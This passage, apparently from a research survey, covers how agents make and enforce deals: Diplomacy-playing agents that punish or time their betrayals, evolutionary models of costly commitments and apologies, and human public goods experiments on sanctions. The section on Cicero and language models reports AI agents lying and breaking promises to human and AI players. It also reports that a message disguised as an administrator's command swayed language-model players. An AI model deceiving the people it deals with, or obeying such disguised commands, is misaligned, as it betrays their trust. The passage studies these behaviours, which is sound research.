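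Ratios of win rates don't show what an agent loses by punishing, because they average the agents that punish with the Sanctioning Agents that benefit without punishing. In a game with one deviator, everything the deviator loses goes to the six Sanctioning Agents as a group, even if the agent it betrayed also ends up worse off. Kramár and colleagues note that punishers lose more when many agents break deals. A punisher may then be acting against several agents at once, since its formula subtracts the winning chances of every agent that has broken a deal with it.

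### Learning when to break a deal

Conditional Deviators break a deal whenever they expect even a slight gain, so they provoke punishment early in the game. The Learned Deviator weighs two things before its first breach. One is how much its chance of winning would rise immediately. The other is how much it has to fear from its strongest current partner, which it measures as

ψ = min(V_j, 1 − V_i − V_j),

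where V_i is the deviator's own chance of winning and V_j is the partner's. A weak partner makes ψ small because it can't do much damage. A partner that is the deviator's only serious rival also makes ψ small, because it would be attacking anyway. If the deviator has a 60% chance of winning and the partner has 35%, for example, ψ is only 5%.

The agent breaks a deal on the first turn in which the immediate gain is above one threshold and ψ is below another. The researchers found the best pair of thresholds by testing many combinations against six Sanctioning Agents. Only these two thresholds were learned, so an agent with a more flexible rule for deviating might find better opportunities.

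The best Learned Deviators kept 99.8% of their peace deals and 99.7% of their deals on exact moves. On average, they waited until turn 82 to break a peace deal, in games that averaged 101 turns, and until turn 93 to break a deal on exact moves, in games that averaged 110. Human players also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive breach late in the game.

The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a deal, but it might have won many of those games anyway, because it waited for positions where it was strong and its partners were weak. Its overall advantage is a better measure of how much breaking deals helped. It won 1.7% more often than each opponent, which corresponds to about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size in 40,000 games, and the real advantage may be even smaller, because choosing the best of many settings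 favours lucky ones.

### Why the threat works in Diplomacy

A game lasts about 100 turns, so an agent that breaks a deal early has to play most of the game against an opponent trying to make it lose. This threat weakens as the game nears its end, which fits the Learned Deviator's tendency to break deals late.

Breaches are also easy to recognise. All moves become public and each deal lists the moves it allows, so a player only has to check whether its partner's move is on the list. This leaves no room for misunderstanding, and a Sanctioning Agent never punishes a partner that kept its word. A vaguer promise, such as to "help in the west this year", would be much harder to police.

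Most importantly, Sanctioning Agents punish a breach without weighing whether it is worthwhile. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fining beam, a selfish agent wouldn't give up reward to fine its partner after the last round. A Sanctioning Agent would, because its programming changes its objective after a breach. The researchers have therefore built in a commitment to punish breaches, even though the deals themselves aren't binding. They tuned the Learned Deviator's thresholds over thousands of games in which Sanctioning Agents always kept this commitment.

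### If punishing were learned

Suppose training also adjusted α, the weight an agent puts on hurting a deviator, and rewarded the agent only for winning. If nobody broke a deal, α would never affect a move, so training would not change it. But even Learned Deviators break a few deals, and training would lower α whenever punishing the deviator reduced the victim's own chance of winning.

An agent that stopped punishing would lose little protection, because the Learned Deviator considers how much it would gain and how strong its partner is, but not whether that particular partner punishes. It behaves well because most agents punish. Punishment is therefore a public good, like cleaning the river in Cleanup, and each agent would prefer the others to provide it. If enough agents stopped punishing, deviators could go back to breaking deals early.

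A selfish agent would probably still punish some deviators, because doing so is also good play. Attacking a deviator that is close to winning helps every other player, including the attacker. The agent would be more likely to ignore a breach if the deviator were weak or if a third player could profit from the fight.

Kramár and colleagues examined these incentives by letting Sanctioning Agents break deals and considering whether they would gain by ceasing to punish. They found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium, so an agent can still gain slightly by changing its behaviour. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperation backed by retaliation can be fully stable. The near-equilibrium is a weaker result than one would expect from the 99.7% figure, which was obtained with punishers that never adapt.

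Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest having the same agents play several games together or adding a system of trust and reputation. Either could make punishing worthwhile for the punisher. If deviators could recognise which agents had punished in earlier games, they would have a reason to choose other victims, which would protect the punishers.

### Cicero and its broken promises

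The agents in these experiments exchanged deals in a fixed format and played only against each other. Meta AI's Cicero (Bakhtin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) negotiated with people in ordinary language. It combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning, and was the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the full game.

Meta publicised its significant efforts to train Cicero to be honest, but the survey *AI Deception* (2023) argues that they failed. Playing as Austria, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to. As France, it made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. It also told a human player a false story about a girlfriend to explain an absence.

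A broken promise doesn't by itself show that an agent meant to deceive when it made it. A Simple Deviator breaks deals because it ignores them when choosing its moves, and a planning agent may promise one move and then find a better one. To establish premeditation, researchers need to know what the agent was planning when it sent the message. They also can't tell from the examples how often Cicero broke its word or whether doing so helped it win.

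Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, examined how much Cicero's communication contributed to its success. They ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people through strategy, but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can deceive people occasionally without being good at it.

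*Should I Trust You?* (2025) aims to protect human players by applying Cicero's reward model to a proposal to detect when deception is likely. This could warn players before they rely on a promise, whereas Binary Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents respond only after a partner has broken one.

### Promises between language models

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training, but negotiation doesn't always help them. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that allowing messages often had counterintuitive effects on strong planners such as OpenAI's o1, and that most models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. Kramár and colleagues' agents had an easier task because every message was a precise deal they could test by simulation.

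Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, measured how often models kept their promises. Four models each played France in eight games, mainly against small Mistral models. GPT-4o picked out and classified promises one at a time from the messages of the model playing France, and another instance of GPT-4o compared each promise with that model's next orders. Both breaking a promise and failing to act on it counted as betrayal.

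Average betrayal rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. In the table below, neutrality means staying out of another player's affairs, defence means not attacking that player, offence means joining a coordinated attack, and support means using a unit to help another player's unit.

| Model | Neutrality promises broken | Defence promises broken | Offence promises broken | Support promises broken |
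| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2 made more promises to join attacks than the other models, but this explains little of its high rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

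Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic disadvantages of each kind of promise and broke those that would most limit their freedom. Poor play is at least as plausible an explanation. A model can keep a promise not to attack by leaving its units where they are, and with basic instructions Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a correct order for a specific unit. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. If a model tried to help but got the order wrong, that would have counted as a broken promise.

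The judges weren't fully reliable either. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o's judgments under different settings matched 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The betrayal rates are therefore better evidence that the models were unreliable partners than that they intended to deceive. Even unintentional unreliability matters, because a Sanctioning Agent would soon be punishing such a partner for its mistakes.

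The rates also aren't directly comparable with the Learned Deviator's 0.2% to 0.3%. That agent could always carry out a deal it chose to keep, and it had been tuned against partners certain to retaliate. The language models had no comparable training, and their opponents might not respond to a breach.

Negotiation may have restrained OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models. It kept unusually good relations with other players even when it was winning, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that this made it reluctant to take territory from allies. They compared it with Kimi-K2 in games with and without messages. o3 scored 3.1 points higher without messages, a statistically significant difference, but only 0.65 points higher with them, which could have been due to chance. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers ran only 20 games per model with messages and didn't report a test of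 whether the two leads differed.

Players that use judgement rather than fixed code to decide whether to punish can also be persuaded not to. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which the other six powers, all controlled by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of messages to improve its standing. Lies and sincere apologies won them over much more often than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness and empathy. A message disguised as an administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these approaches, and improved Turkey's standing by more than twice as much. A Sanctioning Agent would have ignored all of these messages, because once a partner breaks a deal, it punishes that partner until the game ends.

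## When agreements cost something: evolutionary models of commitment and apology

In the experiments on reward contracts, agents could propose deals for free. Outside a simulation, somebody usually has to pay to arrange a deal, for example by hiring a lawyer. An agent may then prefer to let others propose deals, just as agents in Cleanup prefer others to clean the river.

Evolutionary game theorists model this problem by asking which strategies survive when individuals copy others who earn more, rather than which strategies a rational agent would choose.

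### How strategies spread by imitation

In these models, each member of a population follows a fixed strategy, such as always defecting. From time to time, one member compares its average payoff with that of another random member and may switch to the other's strategy. If the first earns f_A and the second earns f_B, the first switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. At β = 0.1, a common choice, a member has a 52.5% chance of copying someone who earns 1 more than it does, and a 50% chance of copying someone who earns the same. Better strategies tend to spread, but luck also matters.

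Members occasionally switch to a random strategy instead. Most of the models assume this is so rare that one of two competing strategies always takes over before a third appears. The population then moves from one uniform state to another, and researchers calculate how much time it spends in each.

They also test for risk dominance. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B if A earns more when half the population uses each. In a large population, a single A is then more likely to take over a population of Bs than the reverse.

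### A price for proposing

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, add costly deals to the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Before the game, a player can pay e to offer its partner a deal in which both cooperate. A partner that accepts and then defects pays the proposer compensation of d. The model has five strategies:

- Proposers offer the deal, cooperate if their partner accepts and refuse to play if it doesn't.
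- Cooperators never propose, but they accept every deal and always cooperate.
- Defectors reject every deal and always defect.
- Fake committers accept deals and then defect.
- Commitment free-riders never propose. They accept and keep any deal they receive, but defect if nobody offers one.

When two proposers meet, only one has to pay, so each pays e/2 on average. The paper's main example uses payoffs that are 1 lower than those in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, and gives both players 0 if they don't play. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't affect which strategy does better, so in the running game both players get 1 if they don't play. The table shows what the strategy in each row earns.

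| | Against a proposer | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against a fake committer | Against a free-rider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Proposer** | 2 − e/2 | 2 − e | 1 | d − e | 2 − e |
| **Cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fake committer** | 3 − d | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Free-rider** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a population of proposers, each member earns 2 − e/2 and a lone fake committer earns 3 − d, so proposers resist fake committers if d is greater than 1 + e/2. Risk dominance is a stricter test because it also depends on how proposers fare when fake committers are common. It requires d to be greater than 1 + 3e/4. If e, the cost of arranging a deal, is 0.25, the two thresholds are 1.125 and about 1.19.

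Compensation doesn't deter free-riders, because they keep their agreements. A free-rider among proposers earns 2, slightly more than the proposers do, so a few free-riders can always invade a population of proposers. But free-riders defect against each other and earn only 1. Proposers risk-dominate them if e is less than 2/3.

More generally, if cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b, proposers risk-dominate defectors, fake committers and free-riders when

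e < 2(b − c)/3 and d > c + 3e/4.

Han and colleagues calculated the outcome for a population of 100 with e = 0.25 and d = 4. The population consisted entirely of proposers most of the time, though no state was permanent. Cooperators can replace proposers because they don't give up any payoff to propose. Defectors, fake committers and free-riders can then exploit the cooperators, and proposers can in turn replace these exploiters.

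Once the penalty d was high enough, raising it further made almost no difference. Raising the arrangement cost e above its limit allowed free-riders, and then defectors, to take over. For a designer, this suggests that keeping the arrangement cost low matters more than making the penalty severe.

Han and colleagues also compared commitments with costly punishment, where players pay to punish defectors without any prior agreement. When punishing cost about 0.05, the punishment had to take about 14 from a defector to produce as much cooperation as commitments did. At higher costs, punishment worked better, because it also deterred free-riders. Another advantage of commitments, however, is that only players that accept a deal can owe compensation, whereas punishers may also target cooperators.

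These results assume that a player who breaks a deal always pays the compensation. If the player pays only with probability p, p × d has to exceed the threshold. With e = 0.25 and p = 0.5, d would have to exceed 2.375.

### Sharing the cost, and when free-riders help

Proposers can counter free-riders by refusing to play unless their partners pay half the cost of the deal. In the running game, this raises the limit on e from 2/3 to 2 and lowers the threshold for d to 1 + e/4. If deals cost almost nothing, proposers do slightly better by paying the full cost themselves, because asking for a contribution puts some partners off.

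This analysis allows at most two strategies in the population at once and doesn't test for stable mixtures. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2017) uses a method that tests for them. It also includes every combination of whether a player proposes deals, accepts them, cooperates under a deal and cooperates without one.

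They found that proposers and free-riders often coexist. With e = 0.25 in the running game, their formula gives a mixture of 86% proposers and 14% free-riders, in which both earn about 1.86. When they removed the free-riders, proposers made up the whole population and cooperation rose slightly.

The result changed when proposers had to pay e before knowing whether their partner would accept. Defectors then took over unless free-riders were present. A proposer among defectors earns 1 − e, less than the defectors' 1, so proposers can't get established. Without proposers, free-riders defect and earn as much as defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. With e = 0.25, once free-riders make up more than a quarter of the population, a new proposer meets enough willing partners to earn more than 1.

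### Groups: refusing to play or restricting access

*Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2014) extends the model to public goods games in which N players can each contribute 1 unit and contributions are multiplied by r. It compares two ways proposers can respond when someone rejects the deal.

The first is to refuse to play unless everyone agrees. Proposers then risk-dominate free-riders if the cost of arranging the deal is at most

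(r − 1) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N).

With r = 3, the limit is 0.88 for five players and 0.68 for ten. Han and colleagues say the limit rises with group size, but in their formula it can do so only if r also rises.

Larger groups also have more trouble reaching full agreement. If 90% of the population would accept, a random group of five agrees unanimously 59% of the time, and a group of ten does so 35% of the time. Reward contracts that need everyone's consent have the same weakness.

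The second response is to play anyway but pay extra to reduce what non-committers receive. Suppose three of five players contribute 1 each and r is 3. Without restriction, all five receive 1.8, so contributors keep 0.8 after subtracting their contribution. If each non-committer instead gets a quarter of a contributor's share, contributors receive 2.57 each and non-committers receive 0.64. Contributors then keep 1.40 each after subtracting their contribution and an equal share of total costs of 0.5.

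Restricting access becomes more attractive as groups grow, partly because more proposers can share its cost. With r = 3 and a cost of 0.25 for arranging the deal, complete exclusion is worth up to about 3.3 in a group of five and 5.9 in a group of ten. If proposers can't restrict access at all, they do better by refusing to play. Han and colleagues assume that an institution collects compensation and enforces the restrictions, so the model applies only where such an institution exists.

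### How many players must agree

Proposers can also go ahead once enough players have agreed, as international treaties often do. The Montreal Protocol on ozone needed ratification by 11 countries, the Kyoto Protocol by 55, and a convention on the north-east Atlantic by every negotiating party.

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, study proposers who play only if at least F members of the group, including themselves, commit. A higher F leads to more abandoned games, while a lower F lets more outsiders benefit from the others' contributions. With five players and r = 3, if four commit and the game is played, each committer gets 1.4 and the outsider gets 2.4. If F were 5, the game would be abandoned and all five would get 0.

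If deals cost anything to arrange, proposers risk-dominate defectors only when r + F is greater than N + 1. In a group of five, F must be at least 4 when r is 3, and at least 3 when r is 4. The numerical results also showed that proposers needed more committers when contributions produced less or deals cost more, while the amount of compensation made almost no difference.

Defectors can still invade when this condition holds. With F = 4, a lone defector in a population of proposers earns 2.4, while the proposers earn at most 2. Proposers do well in the model because they can take over a population of defectors more easily than the reverse.

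Han and colleagues also considered deals that last several rounds, where proposers must decide whether to continue if some committed players don't contribute. In games of fewer than about 10 rounds, proposers could tolerate some missing contributions. In games of more than about 40 rounds, they needed as many contributors to continue as they had needed committed players to start.

### Revenge after a broken deal

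In the Diplomacy experiments, Kramár and colleagues' agents carried out their orders exactly, so they never broke a deal by accident. Agents that make mistakes can lose an agreement that both sides wanted to keep. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players sometimes do the opposite of what they intended. A game lasts ten rounds on average, and a deal ends when someone defects and pays compensation.

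Even rare mistakes soon end a deal. If each player makes a mistake in 10% of rounds, both cooperate as intended in 81% of rounds, and a deal lasts fewer than four rounds on average. With a 1% error rate, the average is more than eight rounds.

The most successful strategy was to propose a deal, cooperate while it lasted and then defect in every remaining round. Once players could make deals, this did better than both tit-for-tat and leaving the game after a breach. Despite the retaliation, players cooperated more than they did without deals.

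This kind of revenge is easier to sustain than punishment in Diplomacy. A Sanctioning Agent may lower its own chance of winning to hurt a deviator, but a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma takes revenge by defecting, which earns more in the current round. The player therefore loses by taking revenge only if its partner would otherwise have resumed cooperating.

### Why an apology has to cost something

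Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player apologise for defecting by paying its partner an amount γ. The partner forgives it and the deal continues. Apologies sustained cooperation best when γ was higher than the cost of cooperating but lower than the compensation for breaking the deal.

The lower limit prevents players from profiting by defecting and then apologising. If γ is 0.5 in the running game, a player that defects and apologises in every round earns 2.5 per round from a cooperative partner, more than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and leaves the partner with 0.5. If γ is 1.5, the same behaviour earns only 1.5. A player that means to cooperate pays for an apology only when it makes a mistake.

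When the apology cost γ was below the cost of cooperating, players that defected and apologised in every round took over. Cooperation then fell below the level that players reached through revenge alone, without apologies.

Apologies also failed when their cost, γ, was very high, because players did better by letting the deal end. With a cost of cooperating of 1 and compensation of 4, apologetic proposers did best when γ was between 1 and 4. When players made mistakes in 10% of rounds, these proposers remained the most common type until γ reached about 7. They may have succeeded while paying more than the compensation because an apology also preserves the deal.

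Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology sincere if it costs enough, regardless of the apologizer's state of mind. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, which models guilt, notes that apologies can also work without such a cost if nobody can fake them.

In another version, players chose both how much to pay when they apologised and how much to demand before forgiving. Players always did badly if they demanded more than they would pay. Two such players could never forgive each other, so their deals ended at the first mistake.

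Some of the players that exploited cheap apologies proposed deals and then defected. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* had excluded this strategy because other strategies always did better in a one-round game. In the later work that allowed mixed populations, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues again found that cheap apologies led to exploitation, but by players that accepted deals without proposing them. The finding that cheap apologies lead to exploitation is therefore more robust than any prediction about which players will exploit them.

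The role of free-riders also depends on the length of the game. In repeated games, they no longer formed stable mixtures with proposers and usually reduced cooperation. Setting up a deal reduces a proposer's payoff only once, however many rounds the deal covers, so proposers need less help becoming established.

### Rewards for keeping a deal

An institution can reward players that keep a deal instead of fining those that break it. This costs more when everyone cooperates, as with the principal in the Coin Game, which could pay agents but not fine them. But a reward gives players a reason to accept the deal, whereas a fine may lead those who would have accepted and then broken it to reject it.

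A reward just for accepting a deal would be less useful. Players would receive it whether or not they kept the deal, so it would also attract fake committers.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) studies commitments in a game that players can leave. Each of its 18 strategies specifies whether a player accepts a commitment and whether it cooperates, defects or leaves with and without one. A strict commitment rewards only players that cooperate, while a flexible one also rewards those that leave. The flexible version discourages defection, but it gives players no extra reason to stay and cooperate because leaving earns the same reward.

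*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) studies commitments between players who each choose one of two technologies. They can agree that one will take the more profitable technology and compensate the other. A player breaks the agreement by taking that technology without compensating the other. A third party organises the commitments before play and can reward compliance or punish breaches.

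Players' locations can matter as much as their incentives. In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024), players interact only with their neighbours, and a commitment takes effect once the number of players who accept it reaches a threshold. Without rewards or punishments, a low threshold favoured players that rejected commitments, cooperated with each other when no commitment formed, and defected when one did. A high threshold favoured players that accepted commitments and cooperated only if they took effect. The model then adds punishment for breaking a commitment and rewards for keeping one, separately.

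### Terms that the players cannot change

The researchers set what these deals require, what they cost and the penalty for breaking one. Proposers in the Prisoner's Dilemma model can ask only for mutual cooperation, and they earn slightly less than the free-riders they meet. In the reward-contract game, the proposer can demand a signing payment and keep all the gains. If players could invent and copy such terms, selection might favour the deals that paid proposers most.

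*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that commitment can evolve even when it harms the common good. Commitment can also spread by giving an individual a larger share of a fixed total. In the reward-contract game, for example, a responder committed to rejecting any offer below 2 could get 2 instead of 1 if proposers recognised the commitment and offered an even split. If they didn't, the responder would reject their offers and both sides would end with 1.

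The strategies in the evolutionary models are also fully specified from the start, whereas learning agents have to discover how to keep a deal. Penalties can deter learning agents from signing deals before they learn to keep them, as in the chip-giving game, but raising compensation in the evolutionary models has no such side effect. The repeated games have no known last round, and none of the strategies can wait for a good moment to break a deal, which the Learned Deviators did in Diplomacy.

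## How people set up enforcement in public goods experiments

People in laboratory experiments, unlike the players in the evolutionary models, have been able to choose whether to have enforcement, whom it covers and who pays for it. They play for money and often do not act selfishly, whereas researchers assume selfish behaviour in most experiments with learning agents.

### Paying into the pot and paying to punish

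*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) uses a standard public goods game. Four players each receive 20 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each earns 20. If one player keeps all 20 points while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the contributors earn 24 each.

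Suppose players can punish each other after seeing the contributions, and each point spent takes 3 from the target. The free-rider gained 12 points by not contributing, so a contributor could make free-riding unprofitable by spending 5 points to take away 15. The punisher would then end the round with 19 points, while the other two contributors would keep their 24 and gain just as much if the free-rider contributed in future. Each contributor therefore prefers someone else to punish, as selfish players would in Diplomacy. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

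Groups can settle who will punish defectors without discussing it. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) varied how much it cost each group member to punish. Groups left the job to the member who could do it at the lowest cost, even when that member lost money by punishing.

Participants can also pay for punishment jointly. In Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 and 1988 experiments, as Kosfeld and colleagues describe them in an earlier version of their paper, participants could contribute to a common mechanism that punished free-riders centrally. Such a fund spares individuals from confronting anyone, but the second-order problem remains if payment is voluntary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013) point out in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* that the sanctioning system is itself a common good that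 people can exploit.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose in every round whether to live with sanctions. Their experiment had 84 participants in seven groups of 12, and each group played 30 rounds:

1. Each participant joined either a community with sanctions or one without.
2. Everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Contributions within each community grew by 60%, and its members shared the result equally.
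3. Everyone received another 20 tokens. Members of the community with sanctions could spend these on each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent either gave its target 1 token or took away 3.
4. Everyone saw the results from both communities, but couldn't recognise individuals from one round to the next.

In the first round, 37% chose the community with sanctions. They earned 39.2 tokens on average, compared with 44.3 in the community without sanctions. By the last round, 93% chose sanctions, contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4. The few in the community without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Punishment greatly reduces earnings while there are many free-riders, because the punisher and the target both lose tokens, but it is rarely needed once most people contribute.

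Only about 22% of the high contributors punished low contributors, so most of them left the punishing to others. Punishing was probably a poor investment for a selfish player. The researchers estimated that each token of punishment raised the target's next contribution by about 0.44 tokens. In a community of 12, the punisher's share of that increase is about 0.06 tokens per round, so the effect would have to last 17 rounds to repay the token.

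Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. They decided beforehand that a laboratory would count as a successful replication if, in the final round, at least 75% of participants and a majority in most groups chose sanctions, and if contributions and earnings were both significantly higher with sanctions. Five laboratories met these criteria. In Oxford, only 64% chose sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings wasn't significant. Final contributions under sanctions ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich.

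The replication makes it unlikely that the original result was due to chance in one small sample. But all seven laboratories used the same prices for punishment and reward, and Lo Iacono and colleagues call those prices rather arbitrary. They don't know how expensive punishment could become before people stopped choosing it.

The design also gives people an incentive to join that many real institutions lack. Contributions benefit only members of the same community, so anyone who stays out of the community with sanctions gets none of the contributions those sanctions encourage. By contrast, a country that stays out of a climate treaty still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts.

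### Binding only those who agree

Kosfeld and colleagues restored the temptation to stay out and benefit from other players' contributions. In each round, the four players said whether they were willing to join an organisation. Those who were willing then voted, and the organisation formed only if all of them accepted. It cost 2 points, which the members shared. Members had to contribute all 20 of their points, while outsiders could contribute whatever they liked and still receive their share of the pot.

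The computer took the members' contributions, so the arrangement was an action contract among those who signed. In a separate test with 52 participants, members could choose their contributions but faced a fine for contributing less than everything. These members learned more slowly, but the researchers found no other significant differences.

In the main experiment, 88 participants could form an organisation and 76 could not. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds. In about half of the groups, each point in the pot paid every player 0.4, and in the rest it paid 0.65. The next table gives the earnings if outsiders contribute nothing and how often willing players went ahead with forming the organisation.

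| Return per point | Players willing to join | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | Organisation formed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36.0 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44.0 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | no outsiders | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46.0 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59.0 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | no outsiders | 91% |

Without an organisation, selfish players would contribute nothing and earn 20, so an organisation is worthwhile only if its members earn more than that. This takes at least three members at the lower return and two at the higher one. The strictest version of the selfish theory predicts organisations of exactly these sizes, because a member of a larger one could drop out and free-ride while the others went ahead, whereas dropping out at the minimum size would end the organisation.

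About three-quarters of the organisations people formed included all four players, and people usually turned down smaller ones that would have paid them more than 20. At the lower return, the option of organising raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6. At the higher return, contributions averaged 14.1 with the option and 12.4 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

### Why people refuse an organisation that would pay them

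Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of earning less than others. The model they use averages a player's shortfall over all the other players and subtracts α points of satisfaction for each point of that average. With three members and a return of 0.4, a member earns 3.3 points more than if nobody contributed, but 20.7 less than the outsider. The average shortfall over the other three players is 6.9, so a player refuses if α is above 0.48.

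At the higher return, the gap is the same but a member gains 18.3. By the paper's formula, α must exceed about 2.66 for a member to refuse. (The paper prints 2.23, but the formula gives that value for a return of 0.6.) People should therefore refuse less often when the public good is more productive, as they did in the experiment.

Refusing also lost players less than the selfish theory suggests. When no organisation formed at the lower return, players still contributed 4.2 points on average, which gave each of them about 22.5. A member of a three-player organisation would have earned 23.3, less than a point more. At the higher return, the difference was nearly 5 points by the same calculation. These figures are rough because they average over all rounds without an organisation.

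Players also have a selfish reason to refuse. The same four people played 20 rounds together, so three willing players could turn down an organisation now to pressure the fourth into joining later. At the lower return, giving up 3.3 points in one round would be worthwhile if it brought an extra 8.2 points in each later round. Kosfeld and colleagues emphasise fairness, and their results fit that account, but I don't think the experiment can separate fairness from this pressure. Changing the groups every round would help, because players could then no longer refuse in order to earn more from the same group later.

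Failing to agree may also lower contributions. At the higher return, people contributed 8.5 points when they could have formed an organisation but failed to, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. The difference was only marginally significant, and it may have arisen because less cooperative groups failed to agree more often.

### Voting for fines or for punishment by peers

A vote that binds everyone in a group leaves no one the option of staying outside. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) had groups vote before each of six phases. Each vote was between two of three arrangements: no sanctions, informal sanctions that individuals impose on each other, and a formal scheme. The formal scheme automatically fined players for every point they kept, and it had a fixed cost even if no one was fined.

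With a return of 0.4, a player loses 0.6 on each point contributed, so a fine above 0.6 per point withheld is enough to make a selfish player contribute everything. Full contribution raises each player's earnings from 20 to 32. If the scheme costs 10% of that gain, each player ends with 30.8, and if it costs 40%, each ends with 27.2. Selfish players should vote for the scheme at either cost, because they don't expect anyone to pay for informal punishment and would otherwise end with 20.

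Most groups chose formal sanctions when the scheme cost 10% of the gain and the fine was large enough to deter free-riding. When it cost 40%, most preferred informal sanctions. This is reasonable if players expect others to punish free-riders at their own expense, as many did. Informal sanctions have no fixed cost, and players may rarely need to carry out a believable threat.

People were reluctant to allow informal sanctions at first, and some players punished contributors instead of free-riders. The victims were more likely to vote for formal sanctions over informal ones. Even so, informal sanctions became more popular with experience. Both informal sanctions and fines too small to deter a selfish player seemed to work better when a group had voted for them than when the researchers imposed them. The 2014 version by Markussen and colleagues still reports that groups chose informal sanctions,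 and succeeded with them, surprisingly often.

### A standing fund and the trap it sets

Researchers distinguish peer punishment, where individuals pay to punish particular people, from pool punishment, where they pay in advance for something like a police force. Pool punishment costs money even when everyone cooperates and peer punishment would cost nothing.

Sigmund and colleagues compared peer and pool punishment in a 2010 evolutionary model. Players could contribute, defect, use either kind of punishment or stay out of the game for a small, safe income. The result depended on second-order punishment, meaning fines for people who contribute to the public good but not to punishment. The model predicts that players mostly use peer punishment without these fines, and that pool punishment takes over when they are added, although players then earn less.

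When everyone contributes, second-order fines (fines for not punishing defectors) have little effect on peer punishment. Until someone defects, a player who would punish defectors looks the same as one who wouldn't. A punishment fund avoids this problem because it shows who has paid into it before anyone defects.

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested these predictions with real money. In their main treatment, eight groups of five could use both kinds of punishment. Each player could take a safe €0.40 or join the game and choose whether to contribute €0.50, which the researchers multiplied by 3.1 and divided among those in the game. Supporting the police cost €0.50 per round, and every supporter added €1 to each offender's fine. After ten rounds, the researchers began to treat contributors who didn't punish as offenders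 too.

If all five players contribute and pay for the police, each earns €0.55 per round. Each would earn €1.05 if they all stopped paying for the police, but a player who stopped alone would save €0.50 and be fined €4. The group therefore keeps paying for the police even though there is nobody to punish.

In the last ten rounds, most group members paid for the police 87.5% of the time on average, and peer punishment almost disappeared. Defection fell, but so did average earnings. In other groups, which could use only pool punishment, the new fines cut earnings by about a third.

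The title's claim that people "prefer" pool punishment is therefore a little strong. Before the second-order fines began, people used neither kind of punishment much, though they used the pool slightly more. After that, refusing to pay into the pool was very expensive. The players also didn't solve the second-order problem themselves, because the researchers wrote the rule that fined non-payers and the computer applied it.

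### Promising to pay a partner

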